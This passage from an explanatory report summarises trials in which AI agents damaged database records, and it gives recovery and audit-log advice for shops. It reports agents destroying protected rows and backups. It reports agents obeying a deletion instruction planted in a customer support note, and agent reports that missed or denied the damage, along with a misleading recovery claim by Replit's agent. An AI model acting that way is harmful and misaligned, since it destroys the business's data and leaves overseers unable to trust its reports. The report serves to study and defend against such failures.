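The engines differed on only one mistake, deleting a table inside a transaction that was then cancelled. Cancelling restored the table in PostgreSQL and SQLite, but not in MySQL and MariaDB, which make such a deletion permanent immediately. A shop that relies on transactions has to check which commands its database can cancel.

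The scripts also tested two ways of blocking mistakes. Least privilege, the narrow set of permissions that a vendor's documentation recommends, stopped every deletion of a table, but only a quarter of the mass deletions of rows and none of the mass updates. A list of forbidden command patterns stopped half of the mass deletions and all of the mass updates. The list's results overstate how well it works, because the same people wrote both the list and the mistakes in the same week. Neither method stopped the test clean-up that ran on live data, because the agent was allowed to use every command in it.

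### Live agents on nine engines

Kaya and colleagues then ran 9,468 trials on nine engines, using live agents driven by six small open-weight models. Most tasks contained a hazard that the instructions didn't mention. One task asked the agent to free up disk space quickly, and another asked it to tidy the live data by removing everything outside a list of five tables. The agents had no backups beyond what each engine keeps by default.

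The table covers the four main models, with 432 trials per engine and setting. With default settings, the agent usually had administrator rights. "Original rows" excludes trials that damaged only the orders table's backup copy, which was stored beside the live data.

| Engine | Any protected rows, default | Any protected rows, least privilege | Original rows, default | Original rows, least privilege |
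|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | – | about 6% | – |

Agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of the 432 default trials with Cassandra, but Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before anyone deletes or empties a table, and those snapshots reversed every loss. So the fact that these trials had no permanent losses doesn't mean that agents were more careful with Cassandra. The snapshots don't cover edits to single rows, which caused the one permanent loss under least privilege.

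ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes. Kaya and colleagues tested recovery seconds after the mistake, so an operator who noticed after ten minutes would have lost more than the results table indicates.

Of the 392 default trials with a permanent loss, 215 damaged only the backup copy. In 154 of those 215, the agent was following the instruction to remove everything not on the list, and the list did not include the backup. Losing a backup is less serious than losing the orders themselves, so the columns for original rows are a better guide to lasting harm. The result is also a good reason not to keep a backup where the agent works.

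Least privilege did little to prevent the loss of original rows on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse. It blocked commands that delete or empty a whole table, but it still allowed agents to delete and edit rows, because maintaining records usually requires both. In the disk-space task, agents that couldn't empty a table deleted its rows instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Between a third and slightly over half of the losses on these four engines came from another task, in which a customer's support note contained an instruction to delete cancelled orders.

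Valkey and Kafka improved because least privilege removed the commands that caused nearly all their losses. The equivalent for the refund agent would be to withhold permission to delete rows, since the agent never needs to delete an order.

### How far these results carry

The test setup increased some of the losses. On Valkey, live data was stored in the area where every connection starts. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials in which data was lost, an agent that was supposed to clear test data emptied the live area instead. MySQL keeps a log of changes by default, which might have allowed recovery on a real server, but Kaya and colleagues loaded the data with the log off and cleared the log before each trial.

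The models are a bigger limitation. Most had 4 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey they completed only 8–26% of ordinary tasks. A stronger model might make fewer or different mistakes. Default loss rates for the four main models ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%, as wide a spread as between database engines, so the choice of model may matter as much as the choice of engine.

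The 432 trials per engine also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because each engine had only 12 core tasks and repeating a task almost always gave the same outcome. The differences between neighbouring engines in the table may therefore mean nothing. Kaya and colleagues also added two important analyses after seeing their first results: the recovery tests on Cassandra and ClickHouse, and the count of original rows.

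Four of the seven preregistered hypotheses failed, including the prediction that the same scripted mistake would often cause permanent loss on one engine but not another. Two of the three that passed did so largely because of how the experiment defined its settings. The third, that attempted damage varies more between engines than between models, depended on a measure that missed some updates and counted writes the user had asked for.

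The strongest findings are those with a clear mechanism. An automatic snapshot restores a deleted table whichever model deleted it, and an agent with permission to delete rows can delete the wrong ones. The percentages are much less likely to hold elsewhere. Kaya and colleagues also tested only database commands, while the agents in the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents deleted cloud services that contained databases.

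### Agents that leave no account of the damage

The obvious first step after an accident is to ask the agent what it changed. However, Kaya and colleagues found that of the 739 runs that caused any damage in the main trials, at least 149, or 20%, ended without a usable account of the damage.

In 123 of these runs the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had reached the limit of 15 turns. A higher limit would probably reduce that number, but real agents also run out of time or crash. At least 26 of the 616 written reports missed or denied the change. The true number could be higher, because nobody reread the reports that the scoring program had accepted.

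An agent's statements about recovery are no safer. If Lemkin had believed Replit's agent, he might never have tried the rollback that worked.

### What to test before the agent may write

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of agent security, recommends planning recovery at deployment instead of improvising it after an incident. The way to find out whether the plan works is a timed restore. The shop could run one like this:

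1. Copy the live system into a test system, including the agent's permissions.
2. With the agent's credentials, try to delete the backups and to shorten how long the system keeps them. Both attempts should fail.
3. Plant some damage. Delete a table, change 200 addresses and add an administrator account.
4. Add ordinary new orders, as customers would before anybody noticed.
5. Start a clock, and have whoever would be on shift restore the records.
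6. Use a state diff to check that the damage is gone and the new orders are still there.

The shop learns how long it would be unable to operate and how much work it would lose. If it backs up only at 2 am and an agent deletes the database at 11 pm, it loses 21 hours of orders unless it can recover them from a log of changes. Those figures should influence how much the agent may do. A shop that can't survive a day without its order records shouldn't give an agent any permission that could leave it without them for that long.

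Grigorev now tests a restore every night. A program builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. It then keeps the copy as a spare until the next night. Recovery in February took 24 hours, mostly because he had to wait for Amazon to find and restore a hidden copy. The row count shows that the database opens, but not that its contents are correct, so the shop should also compare a sample of orders.

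The agent should stay switched off until someone finds the cause of the failure, because resetting it to an earlier saved state may not remove the fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents, mostly on research questions. A reset would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A language model made these judgements, so the numbers are approximate.

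The shop also needs a log kept by the software that carries out the writes, not by the agent, and the agent should have no permission to edit it. The log should include the time, arguments and result of each write, along with the record's old value so that staff can restore it.

The record of the agent's past attempts and their effects has to be stored outside the database that the shop might restore. Suppose the agent pays a $40 refund for a kettle at 10:00, and the shop later restores its database to its 9:55 state. The refund disappears from the database, but the customer still has the money. Anyone who looks at the order, including the restarted agent, will conclude that the shop owes the refund and may pay it again. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that this record survive a rollback.

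The shop can test the log by having the agent make a batch of writes in the test system, some of them wrong. Someone who didn't watch then uses the log, without the agent's report, to list every record that changed, its old value, and any payments or messages the agent sent. The list of records should match the state diff, and the payments and messages should match what the test versions of the payment and email services received.
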